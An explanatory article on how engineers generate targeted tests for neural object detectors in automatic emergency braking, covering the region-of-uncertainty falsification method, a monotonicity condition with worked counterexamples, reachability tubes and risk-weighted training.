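# Targeted tests for object detectors in automatic emergency braking: how they are generated and what their coverage shows

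## Emergency braking with a learned detector

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. In many cars, a neural network helps detect obstacles in images from a forward camera. Neural networks get some images wrong. Many of these errors are harmless, and engineers use targeted testing to look for the harmful ones. They use a model of the whole vehicle to work out in which situations a network error could cause a crash, generate test images of those situations, and check in simulation whether the car does crash.

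NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, describes automatic emergency braking as standard on almost all light vehicles, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. How well it must work is still in dispute. The 2024 US standard, FMVSS 127, requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from 2029 to 2031. In the agency's tests of 2025 models, systems had trouble at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). At high speed the car has to detect the obstacle from farther away, and in low light the camera image contains less information.

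### The braking loop

A car with automatic braking is a cyber-physical system, meaning that software controls a physical process. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes a simple version. A radar measures the distance to obstacles up to 30 m away. Beyond that, the system depends on a camera and a neural network, which reports whether there is a vehicle in the picture. A controller uses this information and the speeds of the two vehicles to decide whether to brake. Braking changes where the car is when the camera takes its next picture. Engineers call this a closed loop because the network's output affects its next input.

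The controller relies heavily on time to collision. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), which covers buses and trucks, defines time to collision as the distance to the target divided by the relative speed at a given instant. A car travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) towards a stationary car 60 m ahead has a time to collision of 3.4 seconds. At 30 m, the time to collision is 1.7 seconds.

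The controller uses this number and related safety indices to pick one of four modes. In safe mode there is no need to brake. In warning mode the driver should brake, and if the driver does not, the system switches to braking mode and slows the car itself. In collision mitigation mode the system can no longer avoid a crash, so it brakes fully to limit the damage. Under the EU rules, emergency braking starts when the system demands a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². A proposed change to UN Regulation 152, the international rule for cars, would set this threshold at 5 m/s² and require a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking where there is time for one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026).

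A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is 40 m at 40 mph and 4 m/s². If we assume for simplicity that braking starts as soon as either sensor detects the obstacle, the outcome depends on the network. If the network detects the stationary car at 60 m, the moving car stops with 20 m to spare. If the network misses it, the radar first detects it at 30 m, and the moving car hits it at about 20 mph. Braking at 5 m/s² would not quite prevent the crash, since the car would still need 32 m.

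### Classifiers, detectors and their errors

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, such as "car" or "no car". The networks in the 2017 paper, AlexNet and Inception-v3, are classifiers, although Dreossi and colleagues call the camera and network together an obstacle detector. An object detector in the stricter sense may find many objects in an image or none. For each object it finds, it outputs a class, a rectangular box around the object and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1.

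Engineers who test a detector must decide how closely a reported box has to fit the true box to count as correct. A classifier doesn't require this decision because its label is either right or wrong. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the reported box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000, so the intersection over union is 0.67. Under a common threshold of 0.5, the reported box counts as correct. Engineers also set a confidence threshold, below which the system ignores a box. The number of errors a detector makes therefore depends partly on these two thresholds.

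A missed detection is an object that is present and that the detector does not report. A false alarm is the reverse, a report of an object that is not there. Lowering the confidence threshold usually trades the first for the second, and there is a limit to how far anyone can push this, because false alarms have victims too. A car that brakes hard for nothing invites the car behind to run into it. An amendment to UN Regulation 152, which MarkLines hosts, obliges manufacturers to avoid emergency braking where no collision is imminent. NHTSA has had an investigation open since 2023 into certain Freightliner trucks, with 18 complaints of braking when there was no obstacle in the road, some of which ended with the truck at a complete stop in its lane, Land Line reports. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* adds the case of a driver whose truck jackknifed on a snowy Michigan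 highway after a false activation. (A radar can produce this kind of error as well as a camera.)

### Why testing either part alone falls short

Testing the network thoroughly, separately from the brakes, is difficult because there are so many possible images. A colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels holds 1,800,000 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256 to the power 1,800,000 different pictures, a number with about 4.3 million digits. Nearly all of these pictures are meaningless noise, but nobody has a formula that picks out the road scenes or determines whether any given picture contains a car. A formal proof that the network is correct would need something like such a formula.

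Engineers test the detector on a sample of images and report an average. The error rate in the 2017 paper is the number of false alarms plus the number of missed detections, divided by the number of test images. It gives every image the same weight. Two networks that each fail on 5% of images have the same error rate, even if one fails only on cars so distant that braking can wait and the other fails only on cars at 40 m in the middle of the lane.

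Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to sort road images into "cow" and "not cow", and connected it to the brakes of a simulated car. They kept a fifth of their 1,000 images for validation, and the network classified 95% of those correctly. They then searched for images that it got wrong and ran simulations with them. In most of these simulations, the car hit the cow. Because the researchers chose images on which the network failed, this result does not estimate the car's overall crash rate. It does show that a network with 95% validation accuracy could still make errors that the rest of the car could not compensate for.

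Testing the car without the network, in a simulation where every obstacle report is correct, can reveal faults in the braking logic but not a crash that starts with a wrong report. Adding up the results of the two tests is not enough either, because the consequences of an error depend on when it happens. In the model above, a missed detection at 10 m changes nothing, since the radar has already detected the obstacle. A single missed frame at 50 m probably changes little if the next frame is right, but a run of misses from 60 m down to 30 m uses up all the extra warning the camera was meant to provide. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, make the same point with two images that Inception-v3 gets wrong, one of a vehicle too far away to be a hazard and one of a vehicle slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough that the error could lead to a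 violation of the safety requirement.

### A requirement that a computer can check

To sort harmful errors from harmless ones automatically, a program needs an exact statement of what the car must do. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such statements. Its basic pieces are comparisons on quantities that vary over time, such as "the distance is greater than zero". "And", "not" and "until" combine these pieces, and from them one can build "always" and "eventually". The central requirement for the braking system is short:

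G (dist(t) > 0)

G stands for "always", and dist(t) is the distance to the obstacle at time t. The formula means that the distance is always above zero, so the car never touches the obstacle.

A simulated run either meets this requirement or does not, but a yes or no throws away useful information. The logic therefore also assigns each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. For the comparison "dist(t) > 0" the value at time t is simply the distance. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "always" takes the minimum over the whole run. (The 2017 paper prints the rule for a single comparison with the sign reversed. The results in the same paper follow the usual convention, with negative values for collisions.)

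As an example, the table lists the distance in metres at five moments, one second apart, for the two braking runs described earlier (40 mph from 60 m).

| Run | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network reports the car at 60 m | 60.0 | 44.1 | 32.2 | 24.4 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Network misses it, radar reports it at 30 m | 60.0 | 42.1 | 24.4 | 9.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

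The first run is safe, with 20.5 m to spare. The second ends in a collision. Its last distance is negative because the calculation lets the car continue through the obstacle. The size of a negative value therefore does not measure the severity of the crash. If the calculation continued until the car stopped, the second run would score about −10 instead of −0.7 for the same impact at the same speed.

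The value also depends on which requirement people choose. In the 2018 paper, Dreossi and colleagues require a gap of at least 2 m at all times, which would lower both values in the table by 2. None of these versions of the requirement penalises false alarms. A car that brakes to a halt on an empty road still meets them, so engineers who care about needless braking have to write a separate requirement for it.

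### Falsification and the four-step method

Dreossi and colleagues define falsification of a simulated system as the search for a starting state and a sequence of inputs that make the system violate its requirement, which is written as a formula. For the braking system, the starting state is the initial speed and distance, and the inputs are the pictures from the camera. A combination that causes a violation when the system uses the real network is a counterexample.

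The robustness value makes the search practical. A program simulates a run, computes the value, then changes the inputs and tries again, looking for a lower value. A run that clears the obstacle by 2 m is a better place to continue from than one that clears it by 20 m, but a yes-or-no test would treat them alike. Breach, the tool used in the 2017 paper, searches this way. A counterexample proves that the simulated system can fail, but the program tries only some of the inputs, so finding no counterexample does not rule out failure.

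For a car with a camera, a direct search would still have to deal with all those possible pictures. The 2017 method avoids this by splitting the problem, in four steps:

1. Find the region. Simulate the car without any pictures, once with a network that is always right and once with a network that is always wrong. Keep the speeds and distances that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second, known as the region of uncertainty.
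2. Generate images. Describe the scenes in that region with a few parameters, such as the position of the car ahead and the brightness, and produce a picture for each chosen setting.
3. Find errors. Run the real network on the pictures and record which ones it gets wrong.
4. Check for collisions. Put each error back into the closed-loop simulation and compute the robustness value. If it is negative, the error has produced a counterexample.

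The first step also finds speeds and distances at which the car crashes even with a perfect network. The algorithm in the 2017 paper returns these with its other results, but such crashes need a different fix because better images or more training will not help a car that starts too fast and too close. In the 2018 restatement, the four steps become a cycle. When an error does not cause a violation, the program updates the region and searches the network for more errors, until it reaches an answer or runs out of computing time.

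Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia presented the method at the NASA Formal Methods conference in May 2017, and wrote that to their knowledge nobody had yet tackled temporal-logic requirements for cyber-physical systems with learned components. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2019) published a longer version under the same title in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning*. There they named the region of uncertainty and added the experiment with the cow, which skips the first step and searches directly for images that the network gets wrong. They also acknowledged that their setup differed from a production car, where several sensors feed a shared estimate of the surroundings and the camera delivers video instead of single pictures.

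## The region where detector errors can cause a collision

The first step of the method finds the starting conditions in which the network's output affects whether the car crashes, without generating any pictures. In other conditions, the output makes no difference. For example, a car that starts slowly and far from an obstacle stops in time even if its camera never detects the obstacle, because the radar does, while one that starts fast and close crashes even if the camera is always right.

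### Optimistic and pessimistic models

Dreossi and colleagues describe the simulated car as a model M, which consists of a set of states, a set of inputs and a simulator that computes the state one time step later from the current state and input. For the braking system, an input consists of the initial speed, the initial distance to the obstacle and the sequence of camera pictures.

The researchers make two simplified versions of M. In the optimistic version, M⁺, the network classifies every picture correctly, and in the pessimistic version, M⁻, it classifies every picture wrongly. Neither version needs real pictures, because the simulation already contains the obstacle's position and the program can supply the right or wrong answer directly. Only speed and distance are left to vary.

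The validity domain of a requirement is the set of inputs for which a model satisfies it. Call the validity domain of the optimistic model U⁺ and that of the pessimistic model U⁻. For a stationary obstacle, each is an area on a chart with speed on one axis and distance on the other. (With a moving car ahead, the inputs would also include that car's speed over time.) The region of uncertainty is the difference between the two:

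region of uncertainty = U⁺ \ U⁻

The backslash means "in U⁺ and not in U⁻". Seshia (2017) calls this set the "region of interest" in the slides *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, and describes it as the place where the learned component's output "matters". The region is a set of driving situations, and each point in it stands for all the pictures the camera could take in that situation. In computer vision, the same term usually means part of an image, such as a crop around a possible pedestrian.

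Tools such as Breach approximate validity domains by simulating a sample of the inputs. The edges of the region are therefore estimates, and the tools could miss a small unsafe patch between sampled points.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

Dreossi and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1, which has ten lines:

- Line 1 takes the model M and the requirement.
- Line 2 splits M into the optimistic model M⁺ and the real network.
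- Line 3 computes U⁺. The inputs outside U⁺ lead to a violation even with perfect perception.
- Line 4 splits M again, this time into the pessimistic model M⁻ and the real network. The researchers keep this apart from line 2 only for clarity.
- Line 5 computes U⁻.
- Line 6 subtracts U⁻ from U⁺ to get the region of uncertainty.
- Line 7 searches the region for inputs whose pictures the real network gets wrong.
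- Line 8 runs a falsifier on the original model M, restricted to the inputs from line 7, and keeps those that violate the requirement.
- Line 9 returns the violations from line 8 together with all the inputs outside U⁺.
- Line 10 ends the function.

The algorithm also works without lines 4 to 6, but line 7 then has to search the whole of U⁺, including starting conditions from which the car would stop even without the camera.

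The ten lines describe one pass of the cycle in the 2018 version. When the program updates the region between passes, it cannot delete a point just because one error at that speed and distance was harmless. A different picture or a longer run of errors from the same starting point might still cause a crash.

### The region in the Simulink model

Dreossi and colleagues applied the full algorithm to a car modelled in Simulink, a program for building simulations from connected blocks. The model combines the braking controller with a four-speed automatic transmission. The obstacle is a stationary vehicle, and the car starts 0 to 60 m away from it at a speed of 0 to 40 mph. When the camera detects an obstacle beyond the radar's 30 m range, the system enters warning mode.

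The researchers first computed the validity domain assuming that the car measures every distance exactly and the classifier always detects the vehicle ahead. The controller uses the classifier only beyond 30 m, so they could limit the remaining analysis to starting distances of 30 m or more. They then simulated the car with a classifier that is always wrong, which means it never detects the vehicle, since one is present in every run. Subtracting the resulting validity domain from the first gave the region of uncertainty. This region includes a start at 25 mph and 40 m, from which the researchers later produced a collision using the real network AlexNet.

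They also tried an error from outside the region. Inception-v3 failed to recognise a car in a picture corresponding to a distance of 4.88 m. At that range the controller does not use the classifier, and the simulated car crashed from every speed between 4 and 40 mph whether the classifier was right or wrong.

### An example to work by hand

The region in the Simulink model comes from simulations, and no short formula describes its edges. For a simpler car model, a few lines of algebra are enough to find them. The following example uses illustrative numbers that don't come from any particular vehicle.

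A camera covers the full 60 m and a radar covers the last 30 m. The controller starts to brake once either sensor has reported the obstacle without a gap for 0.5 seconds. It then brakes at 4 m/s² until the car stands still. At a speed of v metres per second, the car travels v/2 metres during the half second and v²/8 metres while braking, so it needs

v/2 + v²/8 metres

to stop. If the camera is always right, the half second begins at once, and the car stops in time whenever the starting distance is greater than this stopping distance. If the camera never reports the obstacle, the half second begins at 30 m at the earliest, so the car also has to be able to stop within 30 m. Setting v/2 + v²/8 equal to 30 gives a speed of 13.6 m/s, or about 30 mph. The region of uncertainty therefore consists of speeds above 13.6 m/s, with starting distances between the stopping distance and 60 m.

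| Start | Stopping distance | Camera always right | Camera always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, 50 m away | 17.5 m | Stops | Stops |
| 15 m/s, 50 m away | 35.6 m | Stops | Hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s |
| 17 m/s, 40 m away | 44.6 m | Hits the obstacle at 6.1 m/s | Hits the obstacle at 10.8 m/s |

Only the start at 15 m/s lies in the region. At 17 m/s, the camera greatly affects the impact speed, but the car crashes either way, so this start falls outside the region. An engineer who cares about crash severity would need a different requirement, such as a limit on impact speed.

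The region takes up about 8% of the chart from 0 to 40 mph and 0 to 60 m. The car stops either way in about 62% of the chart and crashes either way in about 30%. Without the pessimistic model, the search for network errors would have to cover about 70% of the chart instead of 8%. These percentages are shares of the chart's area and don't measure how often drivers are in each part of it.

The region also depends on the brakes, the radar and the road. If the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s², the region begins at 15 m/s and covers about 7% of the chart. If the brakes stay at 4 m/s² and the radar reaches 40 m, it begins at 16 m/s and covers less than 3%. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², it begins at 12 m/s and still covers about 8%, but the part where the car crashes with or without a detector error grows from 30% to 37%. An engineer who changes the brakes or the radar therefore has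 to recompute the region, and test images chosen for the old region may no longer be suitable.

The start at 25 mph and 40 m is inside the Simulink model's region but outside this one. The simple car needs only about 21 m to stop from 25 mph, so the radar is enough to prevent a collision. The car in the Simulink model evidently brakes later or less strongly.

From any point in the region, a detector that is always wrong leads to a crash, but the region doesn't show how many errors a crash takes. Two missed frames are enough when the car starts at 15 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle, with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. To stop in time, the controller needs an unbroken half second of reports, starting within the first 0.96 seconds, before the car is 35.6 m from the obstacle. If the detector misses one frame just before the first half second is complete and another frame half a second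 later, the controller starts braking too late and the car hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s.

Other systems tolerate many more errors. *The missing link* (2021) presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for the perception part of an automated driving system. In its braking example, a dangerous interruption of braking requires at least 14 missed detections. Two separate groups of nine, 18 in total, would be harmless because a tracker fills the gaps. So the order of the errors can matter as much as their number, and the effect of both depends on what the controller does with each report.

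### Do the extremes cover everything in between?

Real detectors are right in some frames and wrong in others. The method assumes that the outcome then lies between the outcomes of the two models. So if the car is safe from given starting conditions with a detector that is always wrong, it should be safe from them with any detector, and those conditions should not need testing. In their 2018 paper, Dreossi and colleagues write "it is expected that" U⁺ contains U⁻. They give no proof, and even if the statement is true, it does not establish what happens when a detector is wrong in only some frames.

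One change to the illustration makes the assumption false. Suppose the designers let the camera overrule the radar to prevent needless braking. Whenever the camera reports an obstacle, the controller ignores the radar for 1 second while it waits for the camera to confirm the report.

A car that starts 50 m from an obstacle at 13 m/s needs 27.6 m to stop. If the camera is always right, the car brakes early and stops with more than 22 m to spare. If the camera never reports anything, the controller never ignores the radar, which detects the obstacle at 30 m, and the car stops with 2.4 m to spare. The car avoids a collision in both extreme cases, so this starting state lies outside the region of uncertainty.

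Now suppose that the camera reports the obstacle in a single frame at 30.5 m and then loses it. The controller ignores the radar for 1 second, in which the car travels 13 m. At 17.5 m the controller accepts the radar again and waits for half a second of unbroken reports, which takes another 6.5 m. The car starts braking 11 m from the obstacle but needs 21.1 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 9 m/s (about 20 mph), a worse outcome than if the camera had never reported it.

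A single camera report does the most harm just before the radar's half second is complete, because the controller then ignores the radar for 1 second and has to start the half second again. If the report comes at that moment, a car that starts more than 30 m away crashes at any speed above 9.4 m/s. Speeds between 9.4 and 13.6 m/s with starting distances beyond 30 m make up about 12% of the chart. This area is larger than the region of uncertainty, and the method would not search any of it. If the camera reported the obstacle in one isolated frame every second, the controller would never use the radar and the car would not brake.

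A monotonicity condition would rule this out: correcting a detector error must never turn a safe run into a crash. To state it exactly, write down a list e with one entry for each frame, 0 where the detector is right and 1 where it is wrong. Let e ≤ e′ mean that every frame which is wrong in e is also wrong in e′. The condition is then:

for every starting point, if e ≤ e′ and the run with e′ is safe, the run with e is safe

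A detector that is always wrong has a list of all ones, so every other list is ≤ it. The condition therefore guarantees that if the car is safe with that detector, it is safe with any detector, and that if it crashes with perfect perception, it crashes with any detector. The condition also implies that U⁺ contains U⁻. The reverse does not hold, because in the example with the ignored radar, U⁺ contains U⁻ across the whole chart but the condition fails.

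The original illustration, in which the controller never ignores the radar, meets the condition because the controller always brakes at the same strength and keeps the brakes on once it has applied them. An extra correct frame can only make the car brake earlier, which cannot cause a crash. Real controllers often vary the braking strength and release the brakes, so they may not meet the condition.

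*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) describes exceptions to a similar assumption, that a car is safer if it starts farther from an obstacle or moves more slowly. In one example, a car travels at 11 m/s, the model updates once a second, and the detector is more likely to report the obstacle at close range. The chance of avoiding a collision is 31.5% from 13 m and 29.6% from 14 m, because the car that starts closer is more likely to detect the obstacle in time for the first braking step. In another example, the controller brakes gently beyond 11 m and hard at 11 m or less. From 20 m away, with a 50% chance of detection at each step, the chance of avoiding a collision is 50% at 9 m/s and 34% at 8 m/s, because the faster car reaches the hard-braking zone one step earlier.

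Cleaveland and colleagues also measured how often such exceptions occur in a small model of emergency braking. They compared 17 pairs of states under each of the 11,664 ways to resolve the model's open choices. For 15 pairs, the state expected to be safer was at least as safe as the other in every case. For the remaining two, this was true in only 50% and 66% of cases. They think these two pairs lie close to a threshold at which the controller changes its braking.

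Their results concern starting conditions, but the controller in their second example also violates the monotonicity condition above, which concerns detections. It brakes at 3 m/s² when the obstacle is more than 11 m away, at 10 m/s² when it is 11 m away or closer, and not at all when the detector misses it. The table shows two runs, calculated here with their equations of motion, that start 29 m from the obstacle at 9 m/s. In both, the detector misses the obstacle at 1 second, reports it at 2 seconds and misses it from then on. The runs differ only in whether the detector reports the obstacle at the start.

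| Time | Missed at the start | Reported at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 29 m, 9 m/s | 29 m, 9 m/s |
| 1 s | 20 m, 9 m/s | 20 m, 6 m/s |
| 2 s | 11 m, 9 m/s | 14 m, 6 m/s |
| 3 s | 2 m, stopped | 8 m, 3 m/s |
| 4 s | 2 m, stopped | 5 m, 3 m/s |
| 5 s | 2 m, stopped | 2 m, 3 m/s |
| 6 s | 2 m, stopped | Collision |

The extra detection slows the car a little, so at 2 seconds it is still 14 m away and the controller brakes gently instead of hard. Despite this exception, the method would still include the 29 m starting point in the region of uncertainty, because a detector that never reports the obstacle also leads to a crash from there. An exception causes the method to miss failures only where the pessimistic model is safe, usually because a second sensor such as a radar provides backup.

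*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of braking controller that comes close to meeting the condition. It calculates how much braking each detected object requires and applies the largest amount, so an extra object can increase braking in that frame but never reduce it. This advantage applies only within a single frame. The controller in the table has the same property, and an extra detection still led to a crash four seconds after the last report.

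### Errors of position and class

A classifier with two labels can be wrong about a picture in only one way, so it is clear what an "always wrong" classifier would do. A detector that reports boxes can miss a car, put it in the wrong place, give it the wrong class or report a car that does not exist, so many different detectors could be always wrong. A model in which the detector reports nothing covers only missed detections.

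A position error can be worse than a miss. Suppose the controller uses the camera's distance instead of the radar's whenever both are available, and the simple car, travelling at 13 m/s, starts its half-second delay before braking when the estimated distance to the obstacle is 30 m. If the camera overestimates the distance by 20%, the true distance is 25 m. The car needs 27.6 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 10 mph. If the camera had missed the obstacle, the controller would have used the radar's distance and the car would have stopped in time. A classification error could have a similar effect if the controller ignores radar reports that match something the camera has labelled as harmless, such as a road sign.

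False detections also need separate treatment. Pham Cong and colleagues add hypothetical objects to the scene and run the planner, the software that chooses the car's action, to find places where an unseen object would change that action. If a false detection has already triggered the hardest braking, no added object can make the car brake harder, so this test finds nothing. The researchers therefore also recheck the detections that led to the current action. Dreossi and colleagues' requirement does not penalise needless braking, so false detections matter in their analysis only if they lead to a collision with the obstacle.

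A more cautious pessimistic model would allow the detector to give any output in any frame, and the falsifier would search for the worst sequence. This search still needs no pictures, but it is much larger. Even if the detector could only report or miss the obstacle, 3 seconds at 30 frames a second would allow 2⁹⁰ sequences. Engineers also use reachability analysis, which computes all the states a car could get into, and functions that assign a risk to each error.

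### What a counterexample still proves

Dreossi and colleagues can answer that a flaw in the region does not invalidate the collisions they find. In line 8, the falsifier runs the original model with the real network in place, and it keeps an input only if the simulated car violates the requirement. A badly drawn region may lead the search away from a failure, but it cannot produce a false one. A collision from line 8 is therefore a genuine failure of the simulated car, whether or not the monotonicity condition holds. (Whether it would also happen on a road depends on how realistic the pictures and the simulation are.)

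The answer does not fully apply to the inputs outside U⁺, which line 9 also returns and which the algorithm finds with the optimistic model alone. If the monotonicity condition holds, the car also crashes on these inputs with the real network. Otherwise, a detector error could prevent the crash, as in the table above, where missing the obstacle at the start saved the car. An engineer can check by simulating these inputs with the real network before reporting them as counterexamples.

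A search that misses some failures can still be useful for finding and fixing faults, but it can't support a claim that the car is safe, because even a thorough search of the region of uncertainty gives no information about crashes outside it. To base a safety claim on the region, testers would have to show that the monotonicity condition holds for their controller, or use a pessimistic model that allows mixed sequences of right and wrong outputs.

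### From falsification to proof

Dreossi and colleagues do not claim to prove that the car is safe. They write that a proof cannot be expected for systems like theirs, which can include strongly nonlinear motion and parts whose inner workings are unknown. They name two additions that would make the method a proof: a verifier that can prove the requirement for the optimistic and pessimistic models, instead of a tool that simulates a sample of starting points, and a systematic way of refining the analysis until it covers the whole region of uncertainty. In the 2018 version, the program may report that the requirement holds if it finds no detector errors and the verifier proves that there are no counterexamples.

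For the simple car in the illustration, the stopping-distance formula can replace the verifier. Covering the region is much harder because each point in it corresponds to a vast number of pictures, and a program can test only some of them. The proof must also include the monotonicity condition. Without it, proving that a car is safe with a detector that is always wrong does not show that the car is safe with a detector that is wrong some of the time.

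Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use a method that does not require monotonicity. Their example is an aircraft that must stay on a taxiway while steering itself with a camera and a neural network. Like Dreossi and colleagues, they first check the system with perfect perception, which exposes faults in the controller. They then compute the weakest assumption, which describes every sequence of network outputs that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway. To find it, they work backwards from the unsafe states and rule out any output that could lead there. Applied to the car with the ignored radar, this method would allow a camera that always reports the obstacle and a camera that never does, but forbid a single report at 30.5 m followed by no further reports.

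The first half of the proof then shows that the system is safe as long as the network's outputs satisfy the assumption, and the second half shows that they always do. Păsăreanu and colleagues automate the first half for systems that they can describe with a finite number of states. They consider the second half infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. Instead, they suggest a monitor that checks the network's outputs against the assumption while the system runs. The monitor usually has no access to the aircraft's true position, since the network is there to estimate it. It therefore relies on the outputs alone and may reject some sequences that would be safe.

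*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) gives only a probabilistic guarantee. It replaces the detector and its surroundings with a model that gives a range for the probability of each possible next state. It proves that this model is conservative with high probability. A program can then compute guarantees for the whole closed loop. The method has been applied to automatic braking with YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA.

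## Other ways to decide which detector errors matter

The region of uncertainty does not depend on which detector is under test. Every situation in it counts equally, regardless of how often the detector fails there or how bad the crash would be. Other definitions use the actual detector, assign a penalty to each error, set limits on the detector's overall performance, or consider how dangerous each object is. These definitions can give very different answers about whether the same error matters.

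### Backward reachable tubes

A backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which a vehicle, driven by its actual controller, reaches an unsafe state within a given time. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) computes such tubes for vehicles that steer by camera. The method requires the vehicle's equations of motion, its controller and neural network, and a simulator that can produce the camera image for any state.

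Their main example is a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A network uses pictures from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a simple controller steers it back towards the line. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 m or more from the centreline. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, with a negative sign if x is itself unsafe. Then define

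V(x) = the smallest value of l along the run that starts at x

The tube contains every state x for which V(x) is zero or less. V is the robustness value of the requirement "l is always above zero", calculated for every starting state rather than for one run.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Lay a grid over the possible states. For the aircraft, the grid has 101 values each for distance from the centreline, position along the runway and heading, or about a million points.
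2. At each point, render the picture, run the network on it and record the steering command.
3. Work backwards from the unsafe states. A state joins the tube if its recorded command leads the aircraft into the tube. (In practice, a program solves a differential equation for V on the grid.)

This method renders each picture only once, while a separate simulation from each starting point would render new pictures at every step. The calculation took about 6.5 hours, and Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that separate simulations would have taken 67.5 days. (At their figure of 6 seconds per run, this means about a million runs, although they give the number as roughly 100,000.)

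They also computed the tube for a network that is always right, as Dreossi and colleagues do with the optimistic model. States in the actual tube but not in this ideal one are failures that the network causes. Many lay near the edges of the runway, where less of the runway is in the camera's view. Others came from a painted side marking that the network mistook for the centreline. When the researchers covered the marking in the images, the aircraft stayed on the runway. At night the network could not detect the marking, so this failure disappeared, but a poorly lit centreline caused new failures elsewhere. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find one case of the side-marking failure.

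For the simple braking car from the previous section, the start at 15 m/s and 50 m lies in the region of uncertainty, but it lies outside the tube if the actual camera reliably reports the obstacle from there. The start at 17 m/s and 40 m lies inside the tube but outside the region of uncertainty, because the car crashes whatever the camera reports.

The tube does not depend on the monotonicity condition, because the calculation uses the network's actual outputs instead of two extremes. It could therefore include the crashes in which a single camera report makes the car ignore its radar, but only if the state included the controller's timers, because the method assumes that the current state alone determines the command. Unlike the region of uncertainty, the tube covers only one picture per state, so a tube computed from morning pictures may not hold at night.

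Computation time grows quickly as more conditions are added to the grid. For an indoor robot with five state variables, Chakraborty and Bansal used a coarser grid that still had 24 million points, and the calculation took 6.5 days. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal replaced the grid with a neural network that learns the tube from samples. The learned tube covers the taxiing aircraft in the morning, evening and night, under clear and overcast skies. They used the failures they found to retrain the aircraft's controller and to train a detector of dangerous images that hands control to a backup while the aircraft is moving. They report that this detector recognised system failures better than methods based on the network's prediction error or its uncertainty. An approximate tube can be wrong, so a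 state outside it is not proven safe.

### The risk of a single error

A tube sorts states into safe and unsafe. To compare two errors in the same state, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, define a risk function:

ρ(s, ε) = CVaR_α[Z(s, ε)]

Here s is the vehicle's state and ε is the error its perception system makes in that state. Z is the total future cost, which is uncertain because later errors are uncertain. The researchers therefore have to assume how likely each error is in each state. They also need a model of the vehicle's motion, its controller and a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

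CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average cost over the worst outcomes. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of outcomes left out, starting with the least costly. Suppose that 2% of the possible futures end in a collision with a cost of 1, and the rest have no cost. With α = 0, the average covers all futures and the risk is 0.02. With α = 0.9, it covers only the worst tenth and the risk is 0.2. The risk equals the expected cost only when α is 0. Corso and colleagues suggest higher values of α when the assumed error probabilities may be wrong, as they will be if the detector hasn't been built yet.

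The paper illustrates the function with a pendulum that a motor must keep upright using camera images. When the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 is less risky than an estimate of 0, although both are off by the same amount. The motor still pushes the pendulum towards upright if the estimate is 0.4, but does nothing if it is 0.

The researchers use the risk function in two ways. The first is to add it to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

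new loss = usual loss + λ × ρ(s, ε)

A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding risky errors. The second is to choose training pictures from states with a high weight w, where

w(s) = (largest ρ(s, ε) over all errors ε) − ρ(s, 0)

The weight w is the extra risk of the worst error compared with no error. If a collision is inevitable, the risk is high but the weight is low, because a correct output would not help. The weight is highest when there is just enough time to avoid a collision if the detector works, so it resembles a graded version of the region of uncertainty. However, calculating w varies only the current output, with later errors following the assumed probabilities, while the region depends on all the outputs in a run.

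Corso and colleagues tested both uses on a simulated aircraft that looks for other aircraft with a camera and climbs or descends to avoid them. They trained versions of the YOLOv5 detector and ran each through 1,000 encounters. If the aircraft did nothing, every encounter would end in a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally at the same moment. Choosing training pictures by weight reduced the number of near mid-air collisions by 33% compared with a detector trained on evenly spread pictures. Adding the new loss brought the reduction to 37%, but the new loss alone helped only slightly. The researchers caution that their method does not guarantee safety.

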